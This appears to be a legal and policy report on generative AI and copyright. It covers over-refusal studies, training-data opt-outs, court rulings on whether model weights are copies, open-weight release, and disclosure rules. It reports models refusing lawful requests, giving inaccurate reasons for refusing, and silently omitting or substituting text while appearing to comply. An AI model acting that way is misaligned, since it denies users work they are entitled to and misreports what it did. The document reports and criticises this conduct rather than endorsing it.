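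Legal scholars call it collateral censorship when an intermediary suppresses lawful speech to avoid liability. Some of these refusals look like examples. But nearly 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, even though it had repeated longer pages without difficulty, so the stated reasons are not good evidence of the real ones.

Models have become more willing to discuss politics. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, sent eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests, such as arguments for and against reparations for slavery. xAI's Grok 4 answered all of them, while Alibaba's Qwen3 answered 53%. Google's answer rate rose from 46% in February 2024 to 91%, and Anthropic's from 36% to 73%, though the earlier test used fewer prompts. The law on liability for outputs changed little over that period, so companies evidently didn't need new legislation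 to refuse less.

A more recent test suggests that one country's speech laws may affect users elsewhere. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes requests sent to ten models in March 2026 for protest flyers and satirical poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about five places with permissive speech laws, including the UK and Chile, and 34% of requests about five restrictive countries, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Every request came from Australia, yet Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Two models refused none of the requests. The Board could not establish whether legal caution, training data or something else explained the difference between the two groups of places.

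Making a model safer does not seem to require over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on harmless prompts that sound dangerous and on genuinely harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts, and this rate was almost uncorrelated with how often they complied with the harmful ones. Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.30% of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B did better on both measures, at 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones.

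These tests deliberately use prompts that a model is likely to misread, so the percentages overstate how often ordinary users meet a wrongful refusal. The same applies to *AOR-Bench* (2026), in which Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts spoken requests, refused 48.80% of harmless requests. Refusals fell when the testers added a written description of the background, so missing context may cause much of the problem.

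AI systems also continue to use protected material when they shouldn't. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) had AI agents build websites, design merchandise and produce pitch decks. The agents sometimes chose copyrighted works even though public-domain alternatives were available. Stricter filtering might have prevented this, but it would not have helped people who wanted public-domain material, such as a Victorian poem.

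### Refusals without a notice, record or appeal

Users can object to a refusal only if they recognise it. Dai and colleagues found that newer models increasingly leave passages out or substitute other text while appearing to comply, rather than refusing outright. A user who does not compare the answer with the original may not notice. In *Sagan's Blue Dot bug*, a developer shows a model stopping partway through a famous passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan. The only explanation was the code "content_filter", which an ordinary chatbot user might never see.

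When a model does give a reason for refusing, the reason may be wrong, and an appeal against a policy that does not exist is unlikely to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, giving the reason that it could not criticise any political leader that way, but it wrote one about Donald Trump all five times the Oversight Board asked.

Refusals can also depend on chance. Dai and colleagues made 100 requests for GPT-4.1 to repeat Wikipedia's page on anti-abortion movements, and it refused 75 of them, although it had not refused the page in earlier rounds. One user may try again, get the answer and no longer have a complaint, while another gives up after the first refusal. A company can also change its policy without telling anyone. In one week of September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from zero to 20%, and OpenAI announced no change.

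Outsiders cannot check private conversations, and the people with the strongest reason to complain may not be in them. Turley could not know how many people had asked about him and received an error. OpenAI promises in its safety documentation for Sora 2 that users will receive notice of enforcement actions and a chance to respond. That would help someone whose account the company suspends, but a single blocked prompt may not count as an enforcement action.

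### What goes missing from training data

A developer can make the same calculation about training data. Suppose it finds a million old pamphlets, each worth $1 to it as training data, and believes copying 5% of them would infringe. If each infringing copy carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $150,000 award, then including a pamphlet costs $75 on average (0.05 × 0.01 × $150,000). Unless the developer can cheaply identify the protected 5%, it will leave out the whole million, including 950,000 it could lawfully use.

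This hidden loss is also harder to reverse than a bad filter setting, because a company can loosen a filter in an afternoon but has to train the model again to add material it left out. However, a chatbot that searches the web may still find the pamphlets.

Opt-outs probably remove much more material. Unlike refusing a Victorian poem, honoring an opt-out is not a mistake, because the owner is exercising a right. But the usual method is a robots.txt file, which the website's administrator controls, so a writer whose story appears in an online magazine may have no say. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 web domains by the research group Data Provenance Initiative, found that robots.txt files and terms of service were often incomplete or inconsistent with each other. It also describes a rapid decline in the web material open to AI training. Some sites restrict access for reasons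 other than copyright, such as protecting privacy or selling the data themselves.

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the robots.txt files of major sources for CommonPool, a public dataset of images and captions. Sites completely blocked AI crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot more often than they did Google's image search crawler, which suggests that many owners objected to AI in particular. Some of the files also named the crawler of Common Crawl, the web archive from which CommonPool came. The researchers suspect that these owners changed their minds after the archive had copied their pages. An opt-out may therefore keep a site's new pages out of future datasets while copies of its old pages continue to circulate.

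Researchers can lose access to material when its publisher objects only to companies using it. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) points out that robots.txt cannot express a condition such as allowing only non-commercial, open-source models. If a newspaper blocks Common Crawl because AI companies train on Common Crawl's archive, linguists who use that archive to study how the language is changing will lose the newspaper too.

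Licensing costs could have a similar effect. EFF argues that research on large bodies of text would often become too expensive or impossible if researchers needed a licence for every work. It says such research is more common in countries whose law protects it. But EFF campaigns against expanding copyright, and those countries may differ in other ways, such as how much they spend on research. A duty on commercial developers need not apply to researchers. The EU already has a separate exception that lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access, and copyright owners cannot opt out of it.

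Excluding lawful material probably affects small languages most, though there is little direct evidence. If a language has 200 million words online and one newspaper published half of them, that newspaper's opt-out halves the training data for the language. An opt-out by an English newspaper of the same size would make almost no difference. A commercial developer also has less reason to pay for a licence when the language has few speakers. The Future of Free Speech already identifies the lack of material in such languages as a gap in what models can express. A public fund could pay for a licence from one small newspaper much more easily than for licences from every English-language publisher.

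### Reducing wrongful blocking

Under a duty of reasonable care, a company that met the standard would not be liable for the occasional copy its precautions missed, so it could risk releasing more answers that might infringe. But if courts judged those precautions only by the copies they missed, companies would block more than necessary. Courts should also consider wrongful refusals, as the Court of Justice did when it upheld Article 17.

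Courts could do this by comparing models. An expert witness could use Al Hasan and Biswas's figures to ask why Llama 3 8B refused fourteen times as many harmless prompts as Qwen 2.5 7B, even though it stopped no more of the harmful ones. But the comparison would need to cover the kind of material in dispute, because a larger Qwen model came last in the Future of Free Speech's political test.

Limiting damages would change the incentive more directly. With v and q as before, the company's threshold depends on the damages as follows.

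| Damages for one work | The company refuses when the chance of infringement is above |
|---|---|
| $150,000 (US maximum if wilful) | 1 in 15,000 |
| $30,000 (usual maximum) | 1 in 3,000 |
| $750 (usual minimum) | 1 in 75 |
| $10 (roughly one lost sale) | never |

If damages were limited to $750, the filter in the earlier example would no longer pay for itself, because it would prevent about $74 in expected damages but cost the company $101 in lost answers. A version with a tenth of the false alarms would cost only $11, so the company would then have a reason to make its filter more accurate. With a $10 limit, however, the company would release even an answer it knew to be a copy, because so few owners sue. The right limit depends on how often owners sue, which will differ between, for example, film studios and poets.

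Lawmakers can also declare certain uses lawful in advance, so that developers face no legal risk in allowing them. Expired copyright is the easiest case to automate because it depends largely on dates. Liu, Sun and colleagues built a tool that looks up a work's legal status before the model answers. It raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate for requests for copyrighted books from 0% to 92%, and a small test found no extra refusals of public-domain works. A law could also set fixed length limits for short quotations, as Germany's does for uploads, but these limits would not identify parodies.

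Few people will appeal against one refused answer when they can rephrase the question. An automatic second check of blocked answers would probably help more people than appeals would. If the check were as accurate as the first filter and made its mistakes independently, it would release about 9,900 of the 9,999 blocked lawful answers and only one of the 99 blocked infringing ones. In practice, both checks would tend to make mistakes on the same passages, so the improvement would be smaller.

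Whether a company would add the second check also depends on damages. The released answers would earn it about $99, but at the maximum award the one extra infringing answer would cost it $150 on average, so it would not add the check. At $750 per work, that answer would cost only 75 cents on average, so it would. Formal appeals are more useful to people like Turley, who face a lasting block and have a reason to contest it.

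Companies could also publish how much they block, but the figures could mislead. A company with the filter in the example could truthfully announce that it catches 99% of infringing answers and blocks only about 1% of all answers. Yet if independent reviewers examined a random sample of 1,000 blocked answers, they would find that only about ten infringed. The Oversight Board also wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to identify the restriction.

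Developers could do something similar for training data by listing the major sources they left out and explaining why. The summaries the EU requires describe what went into a model. If a library learned that a developer had skipped its out-of-copyright collection because of doubts about the rights, it could send proof that the works were free to use.

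## Whether model weights are copies, and what follows for open release

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall downloaded copies, filter their outputs or see how people use them. Its legal position therefore depends heavily on whether the weights themselves are a copy of works in the training data.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) sets out two possibilities under US law. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, the developer infringes by creating the model, and a business that downloads the weights to its own server infringes by making another copy. This holds even if nobody asks the model for the novel, though fair use may excuse both acts. If the weights contain only information from which the system can assemble the novel in response to particular prompts, the model probably doesn't infringe, and liability can arise only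 once there is an output. By then, whoever published the weights may have no connection with the person who produced that output.

If model weights count as copies, people who download them could also be liable even if they never generate anything. Suppose a model contains copies of 100 registered novels and 1,000 businesses download it. At the usual US minimum of $750 a work, each business could owe $75,000, or $75 million in total. Businesses that paid to use the same model on the developer's servers would owe nothing for the weights, because they would never have held them.

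Courts and litigants paid little attention to whether model weights are copies until November 2025, when two European courts reached opposite results within a week. Some early American plaintiffs argued that a model is a derivative work simply because it was trained on their works, and judges generally rejected that. In August 2024, the judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI* let artists pursue a narrower claim, that distributing an image generator amounts to distributing the works inside it. No US court has yet decided whether it does.

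### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the German music collecting society, sued two OpenAI companies over nine sets of German lyrics, including the pop hit "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and the children's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". According to the ruling (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 11 November 2025), it was undisputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on all nine. With web search turned off, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. It answered with recognisable stretches of the lyrics, some mixed with invented lines.

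OpenAI replied that the lawyers had provoked these answers, and showed how a user could do so. It gave the chatbot a riddle in thirteen parts, with clues such as another word for "without breath", the product of six and six, and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper in 2014. Together, the answers produced lines from "Atemlos" and another of the songs, "36 Grad". The judges thought this demonstration helped GEMA, because the riddle had steered the model to the lyrics almost word by word, whereas GEMA's questions contained little more than a title. They reasoned that lyrics of that length and complexity could not have appeared by chance, so the model had to contain them.

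German and EU law define a copy broadly, as any physical fixation that lets people perceive the work, directly or with technical help. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which counts as a copy even though it discards much of the recording, and to a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information through the file. GEMA therefore did not have to show where in the model each song was. The court added that a fixation still counts as a copy if reading it requires full access to the model's parameters. This matters especially for open-weight models, because their publishers provide that access.

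OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception. The court accepted that the exception covers AI training in principle, including the copies a developer makes while assembling and converting its training data. But it held that text left in the weights after training serves no further analysis, so that copy was not made for mining. OpenAI had called the reproduction of training data a "rare bug" that it was working to fix, which made it harder to argue that the copies were made for mining.

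The court went further and said that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with existing techniques, the exception does not cover training on protected works. Taken literally, this would make the exception of little use to developers of large language models, since no known method prevents all memorisation. Advocate General Szpunar later took a more generous view, that training generally counts as mining. The two views may be compatible if the exception covers the copies used in training but not the text the model memorises. Szpunar discusses the trained model itself, but in the part of his opinion on training, which he considers hypothetical. The EU's highest court can therefore decide *Like Company* without settling whether weights are copies.

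The Munich judges held OpenAI directly liable for the outputs because it had chosen and prepared the training data, run the training and designed the model, and because the simple prompts had left the content of the answers to the system. A user who provoked a copy, as in the riddle, could be responsible instead. Adding invented lines did not excuse OpenAI where the original remained recognisable. The court found as few as 25 words from the refrain of "36 Grad" and 15 words from "Männer" original enough for protection. Most extraction studies test passages of 50 tokens, so they may miss shorter memorised passages that a German court would protect.

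OpenAI also failed to show that it was not at fault. The court held that OpenAI had known about memorisation since at least 2021, when researchers, one of them an OpenAI employee, extracted more than 600 passages word for word from GPT-2. The court did not accept the unsettled law as an excuse, because OpenAI should have expected that it might lose. The judges also refused its request for six months to comply. GEMA had sent a warning letter a year earlier, and by OpenAI's own account it could have trained a new model in half that time.

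The order carries a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach and, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, forbids storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

By then the same Munich chamber had ruled for GEMA again, in a case over six songs and the music generator Suno. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing the works as parameters and to stop offering the model in Germany. The order to stop offering the model is closer to what a publisher of weights would face. The law firm CMS notes that this judgment is not final either.

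### Getty's photographs in London

Getty Images, a stock photo agency, sued Stability AI in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights. The case might have tested liability for both inputs and outputs, but Getty abandoned most of its copyright claims before judgment. Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette that Getty withdrew its training claim after admitting it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK. Getty also dropped its claim about copied outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Stability could block prompts on its own service, but not on copies of the model that other people run.

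The remaining copyright claim was secondary infringement, which in UK law includes importing or distributing an infringing copy made elsewhere. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to prove that Stability had imported the model into the UK or dealt in it there, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was infringing.

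Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not allege that the model stores its photographs. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an article. But she held on 4 November 2025 that an infringing copy must contain a copy, and that the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

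This conflicts with the Munich ruling less than it seems to. The Munich court had seen a model reproduce the disputed works, whereas Getty did not claim before Smith that the model contained its works. Getty would have found that hard to prove for most of its pictures, because the early Stable Diffusion weights filled about four gigabytes after training on roughly two billion images, or about two bytes per image. A model can still memorise a few images that appear many times in its training data, and researchers have extracted some from Stable Diffusion.

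Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* concludes that bringing a foreign-trained model into the UK is lawful under the ruling if the weights do not store copies of the work in question. The publisher of a language model that can recite a whole novel could not rely on Smith's finding about Stable Diffusion and would have to argue that its own model's weights do not store copies.

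Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim, because early versions of Stable Diffusion had generated pictures with the Getty watermark. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that the judge held Stability responsible, rather than the person who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data. The Munich court reached the same conclusion about who was responsible.

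In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point that the judge said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). It does not appear to have ruled by early December.

A win for Getty could be worse for publishers of weights than the Munich ruling. Under the Munich approach, a developer that prevents memorisation has no copy in its model. If Getty's reading is right, reducing memorisation would be no defence, because weights could be an infringing copy without containing any photographs. The test would be whether the training would have infringed had it happened in the UK. This would in effect attach liability to training inputs, but enforce it against businesses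 that import or distribute the finished model and know, or have reason to believe, that it was trained that way.

### Is the text really in there?

*The Files are in the Computer*, which the Munich court cited, gives the main argument that memorised works are in the model. If a model recites a text, and neither the prompt nor chance can explain the words, they must come from the weights. For example, the refrain of "36 Grad" has 25 words. If a model that had never seen the song could guess each next word correctly one time in five, it would produce the whole refrain about once in 300 quadrillion attempts (5²⁵).

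US copyright law counts as a copy any material object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", including with the help of a machine. A DVD is a copy even though nobody can read it by eye, so the fact that nobody can read a song from a list of weights is a weak objection to calling the weights a copy.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that extracting text from a model does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy. This argument has some force when a researcher has to give the model half a page to get the next few lines, because the prompt then contributes a good deal to the answer, but much less when a song's title is enough to get its lyrics.

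A better reply, which the same paper attributes to the legal scholar Oren Bracha, is that the text may be encoded but this doesn't matter. Copyright protects expression, and Bracha argues that this protection doesn't cover a physical copy inside a machine. On this view, a court should consider what people get to read rather than what the file contains. The argument works fairly well for a hosted model, where the company decides what leaves its servers. It is less convincing for open weights, because the publisher gives the whole file, including any memorised novel, to people who may be able to extract it.

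Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach, treating a model as a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy but think it the most likely result under current law. (Lemley used to represent defendants in several AI cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but had no clients when the article appeared.) The test would probably favour hosted models, because a company's filter may make extraction difficult, whereas anyone who downloads the weights can see the probability of every token and retrain the model not to refuse requests. The same file could therefore count as a copy when published but not when hosted. The Munich court's test would treat the two alike, because it disregards how hard the text is to extract.

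Even if the weights are copies, an American publisher could still plead fair use, but existing rulings give that defence uncertain support. Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* relied partly on an output filter, which a publisher of open weights could not enforce. Meta won *Kadrey* with an open-weight model, but later tests have cast doubt on the evidence about memorisation in that case.

### What each rule would do to a publisher of weights

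Strict liability for outputs deters open release more than any other rule. In the earlier example, a $1 million filter prevents 95% of claims and a $20 million redesign prevents 99%. If expected damages rise to $30 million, a developer that hosts the model can buy the filter, for a total cost of $2.5 million including the remaining damages. If it publishes the weights, the filter is useless and its cheapest option is the redesign, at a total of $20.3 million. It will release the weights only if doing so is worth more than that, but most publishers give their weights away.

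One advantage of the rule is that it gives a developer that still decides to publish a strong reason to reduce memorisation at the source. But the developer's efforts may not last, because users can restore suppressed text with further training, as the experiments on Llama 3.1 405B showed. The developer might then be liable for what a stranger did to its model.

It is also unclear whom a strict rule would hold liable. OpenAI trained its model and also ran the chatbot, so the Munich court did not have to separate the two roles. With open weights, one company may train the model while another builds a chatbot on it. The second company can add a filter but usually cannot find out what was in the training data. If courts hold that company liable, publishers will be better protected, but small businesses will have a reason to rent a hosted model instead, particularly one whose provider promises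 to cover copyright claims.

Fault-based liability would suit publishers of model weights better, provided courts consider only the precautions publishers can take before release, such as removing duplicates from the training data. If courts treat an output filter as part of ordinary care, publishing the weights would itself be negligent. German copyright law gives publishers limited protection here, because the Munich court found OpenAI negligent on the ground that published research had shown that its models memorise, and every developer now knows of that research.

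The rule that most protects publishers of model weights makes them liable only for helping others to infringe. In the US, where *Cox v. Sony* requires intent, the publisher of a general-purpose model would rarely be liable for its users' copying, unless it advertised the model as a way to copy particular works. This rule gives publishers no reason to limit memorisation and leaves authors to pursue thousands of individuals who run the model on their own computers.

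Input-side rules don't depend on what happens after release. A developer that has licensed its data, or bought it lawfully where that is enough, has met its obligation however many people download the model. The difficulty is paying for the data, though the publisher of a free model would owe very little if the payment were a share of revenue. Copyright owners might also refuse to license their works for open-weight models, or charge more, because they could not withdraw a work from the downloaded copies when the licence ended.

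If a publisher does infringe, remedies designed for physical goods are of little use. German law lets copyright owners demand the recall and destruction of infringing copies unless this would be disproportionate. A publisher can take down the download page, but it cannot recall a file from millions of computers. Anyone who keeps using the file in Germany would be making or holding their own copy.

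Most of these rules also reward secrecy. Researchers could test 200 books on 14 models because the weights were public, so a developer that releases its weights gives potential claimants better evidence than a competitor that only hosts its model. A developer that also lists its training data gives them nearly everything they need. Withholding that list is then the easiest precaution, unless the law requires every developer to disclose its data.

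### What the AI Act asks of open models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of free and open-source general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data, though it exempts them from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. According to the Act's recitals, the two requirements still apply because publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about its training data.

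The exemption also excludes some models that are described as open. It does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. It does not apply if the licence restricts who may use the model, either. Meta's Llama licence probably fails that condition because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

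These duties mostly concern inputs, and an open publisher can comply with them before release. For outputs, the voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories to build in proportionate safeguards against copying. A hosted provider would also forbid infringing uses in its terms of service, but the publisher of an open-source model need only warn against them in its documentation. Complying with these duties and the Code does not protect a publisher from an ordinary copyright claim like GEMA's.

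The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, also warned in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in *Like Company* that a rash decision could push Europe towards AI that non-European multinationals offer as a service, without settling whether creators consent or how they share the revenue. The warning was not specifically about weights, but an EU-wide version of the Munich ruling might well push Europe the same way.

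### What developers have said and done

There is little direct evidence that copyright law has stopped anyone from releasing weights. No major developer appears to have said publicly that it withheld a model because of either November ruling. The clearest refusal on legal grounds came from Meta, which announced in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 then gave no rights to people or companies based there. Meta's complaint was mainly about data protection, so it shows that legal risk can affect open release, but not that copyright has. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in 2025, it cited safety testing and the fact that nobody can take weights back after release.

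There is better evidence of secrecy about data. Meta's paper on the first Llama model named Books3 as a source, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* used that admission in their complaint. The Llama 2 paper, published in the same month as the lawsuit, described its sources only in general terms. Fear of litigation is a natural explanation, though Meta may also have wanted to keep the information from competitors. In June 2025, EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind The Pile, said that lawsuits had not meaningfully changed where companies get their data but had made them much less open about it. It added that researchers at some companies had said lawsuits were the reason they could not publish work on data.

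EleutherAI made these remarks while releasing the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. It trained two seven-billion-weight models on this text and reported that they performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with versions of up to 70 billion weights. They applied websites' current opt-outs to pages collected in earlier years and used goldfish loss to limit recitation.

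Apertus probably comes closest to a model designed for both kinds of rule, and its developers published the training data and methods as well as the weights. They could do this because they planned for it before training began and had access to a public supercomputer. A company that wants to publish a model it has already trained would have to pay to train it again.

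## Who can prove a breach, and in which country

Apertus's developers published its training data, so an author can check whether a particular novel is in it. With most commercial models the author has to guess. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) cites a UK survey in which 22% of artists reported that AI developers had trained on their work and 63% were unsure.

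An input claim fails unless the owner can show that the developer copied the work. Like Company, for example, had no evidence that Google had trained on its articles. In an output claim, the owner can show the judge the output itself, but if it only loosely resembles the original, a US court will usually also want evidence that the defendant had access to the original.

A chatbot's outputs can also support a claim about training inputs. Kochetkov points out that GEMA used prompts to the public chatbot, not disclosure from OpenAI, to prove that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs. But this works only for memorised text. Meta trained Llama on *Sandman Slim*, yet researchers could extract less than 1% of the novel, so its author could hardly have proved the training from Llama's answers.

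### Leaks, lawsuits and statistical tests

Much of what authors know about training data comes from leaks and from what developers disclosed early on. In 2023 *The Atlantic* published a tool for searching Books3, and thousands of writers found their books there. A match shows that a book was in the dataset, but the author still has to show that a developer used the dataset, as the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did using Meta's paper on Llama.

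Website owners can sometimes detect the copying itself, because their servers record visitors. This method fails if the crawler hides its identity. Kochetkov cites *The New York Times*'s complaint against the AI search company Perplexity. The complaint alleges that after the newspaper blocked the declared crawler, undeclared crawlers identified themselves as the Chrome browser.

In the US, a claimant whose lawsuit survives the opening motions can demand the other side's records. Lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data by November 2024, when the company's engineers accidentally erased some of their work. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation in a million, a sample of that size should contain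 about 20 copies, but at a rate of one in 100 million it would probably contain none.

European courts generally order disclosure more narrowly. Under the EU's 2004 enforcement directive, a rights owner seeking disclosure must present reasonably available evidence supporting the claim and specify the evidence the other side holds. An author who doesn't know which datasets a company used will struggle to do either.

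A membership-inference test is a way to show, without the developer's records, that a model was trained on a particular text. It measures the probability the model gives to each word, on the theory that a model predicts text it was trained on better than other text. Most commercial chatbots don't reveal these probabilities, and the signal is weak anyway. Shilov and colleagues' score of 0.59 for a single copy means that their test ranked a sequence from the training data above one from outside it only 59% of the time. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings. Some earlier successful tests had compared older training texts with newer texts the model wasn't trained on, so they may have detected when a text was written rather than whether it was used in training.

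Even a much better test would produce many false accusations. Suppose a developer trained a model on 100 of 1,000 novels, and a test flags half of those 100 and 5% of the other 900. It will flag 50 novels correctly and 45 wrongly, so the chance that a flagged novel was used is about 53%. That is barely enough for a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities.

The 5% is also hard to establish, because measuring false alarms requires texts that closely resemble the disputed novel and that the developer certainly did not use. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues for planting random text in advance. A publisher generates 1,000 random sequences, hides one on its website and keeps the others secret. An expert later ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns them. If the model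 was not trained on the site, the planted sequence has a one in 1,000 chance of coming first.

This evidence is sound but hard to arrange. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus et al., 2024) reached a score of 0.75 with a small model only by repeating long sequences 1,000 times, and ordinary deduplication would remove the repeats. The method also cannot be used for a novel that came out years ago.

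### What developers have to publish

Kochetkov calls the AI Act's public summary of training data the only routine source of information for rightsholders. In the Commission's template, the developer gives the size of the data in broad ranges and names the large public datasets and its own crawlers. For scraped material, the developer lists the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content it took. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

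If a developer scraped a million domains, its summary would therefore list only 100,000 of them. The list will probably include a large newspaper's site but not a poet's personal website. It also doesn't show which pages the developer kept from each domain. For books, the summary can show that a company used a named dataset, but it doesn't have to list any titles.

California's law is less specific. Developers must give a high-level summary covering the sources or owners of their datasets, the rough number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or was licensed. OpenAI's notice lists broad categories such as publicly available information and material from partners. Nearly all models were trained on copyrighted works, so an author learns little from a notice that confirms it. Even so, xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company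 to reveal trade secrets.

Two bills in Congress would go further. Under the TRAIN Act, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work could subpoena the relevant records without first filing a lawsuit. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that the developer had copied the work. The CLEAR Act would require developers to give notice of the individual works they used. Kochetkov notes that both bills serve copyright owners, but many authors have transferred their copyright to a publisher. The bills would reveal which works a developer used, but not what its model retains.

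### Presuming use

France has come closest to reversing the burden of proof. The Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* traces the idea to failed talks between rightsholders and AI companies. In April 2026 the senators unanimously passed a bill by Laure Darcos. Its single article, quoted in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026), would require courts in civil cases to presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if a clue from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption with evidence.

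An author with only a suspicion would still lose. Evidence that the company used the novel might be that it was in a pirate library the company had downloaded, or that the company's chatbot gave details no review mentions. The presumption also covers only use, not infringement, so a provider could still rely on the text and data mining exception.

*De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in a French law journal, defends the bill by arguing that owners have no effective right to sue when training data is secret. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, objects that the bill would require an impossible proof that data was not used, and would multiply lawsuits. A company that trained its own model and kept the data can search it for the novel, so "impossible" is too strong in that case. The objection is much stronger for a start-up that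 builds a product on somebody else's open-weight model. The bill covers providers of systems as well as models, so the start-up might have to disprove the use of data it never had.

The rejected *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have lifted the presumption for providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. This would have rewarded disclosure, but a developer could have escaped the presumption by publishing a summary that did not mention the disputed book.

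The French company Mistral opposed the bill, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Industry groups warned that some models might leave France, though *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) notes that they named none. *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026) reports that a committee of the National Assembly adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November. The next day the deputies ran out of time before reaching the bill.

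The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) asks the Commission for a stronger version. Members passed this non-binding resolution in March by 460 votes to 71. Developers would have to list every protected work they used, and a court would presume use if they did not fully comply. The presumption would also cover material that a chatbot retrieves while answering. If the copyright owner won, the provider would pay reasonable legal costs.

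The weakness is the word "fully", because copyright arises without registration and almost every forum post and holiday photograph would therefore belong on the list. A single omission might expose the developer to claims over works it had never used. A searchable index of web addresses and book titles would be more realistic, since developers already hold much of that information. Courts could then reserve the presumption for companies that refused to publish an index.

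### When buying the book is cheaper

Whether obeying an input-side rule saves a developer money depends on how likely a breach is to be proved. Suppose a developer pays $3,000 for each book it is caught pirating, roughly the *Bartz* settlement's price, and a lawful copy costs $20. Buying is then cheaper on average if the chance of being caught and having to pay exceeds 20 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.7%.

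That is a low threshold, but a developer can stay below it by keeping its dataset secret. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone discovers what the dataset contains, and a 5% chance that discovery leads to payment. The combined chance is 0.5%, so pirating a book costs $15 on average, compared with $20 to buy it. If the developer names its sources, discovery is certain and the average cost of piracy rises to $150 a book.

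A disclosure duty can therefore deter piracy, but it also gives developers who have already pirated books a strong reason to describe their data vaguely or falsely. In this example, a false summary saves the developer $5 million compared with buying the books. With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine for lying would have to exceed $50 million to remove that gain. The AI Act's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, exceeds $50 million only for companies with turnover above roughly $1.7 billion.

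Lawful developers also have reasons to keep their sources secret, since a company that relied on fair use may fear that courts will later disagree. Lawmakers could reduce this fear by limiting damages for developers that accurately disclose their sources before anyone sues, although the limit would have to stay above the price of a lawful copy.

The averages also don't show how the risk is distributed. Discovery usually exposes the whole library at once, and damages for a million books at $3,000 each would be $3 billion. A rich company might buy the books to avoid even a small chance of losing that much. A start-up with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so a 0.5% risk costs it only $250,000 on average. Large damages do little to deter a company that can't pay them, which strengthens the case for checking a dataset before the model goes on sale.

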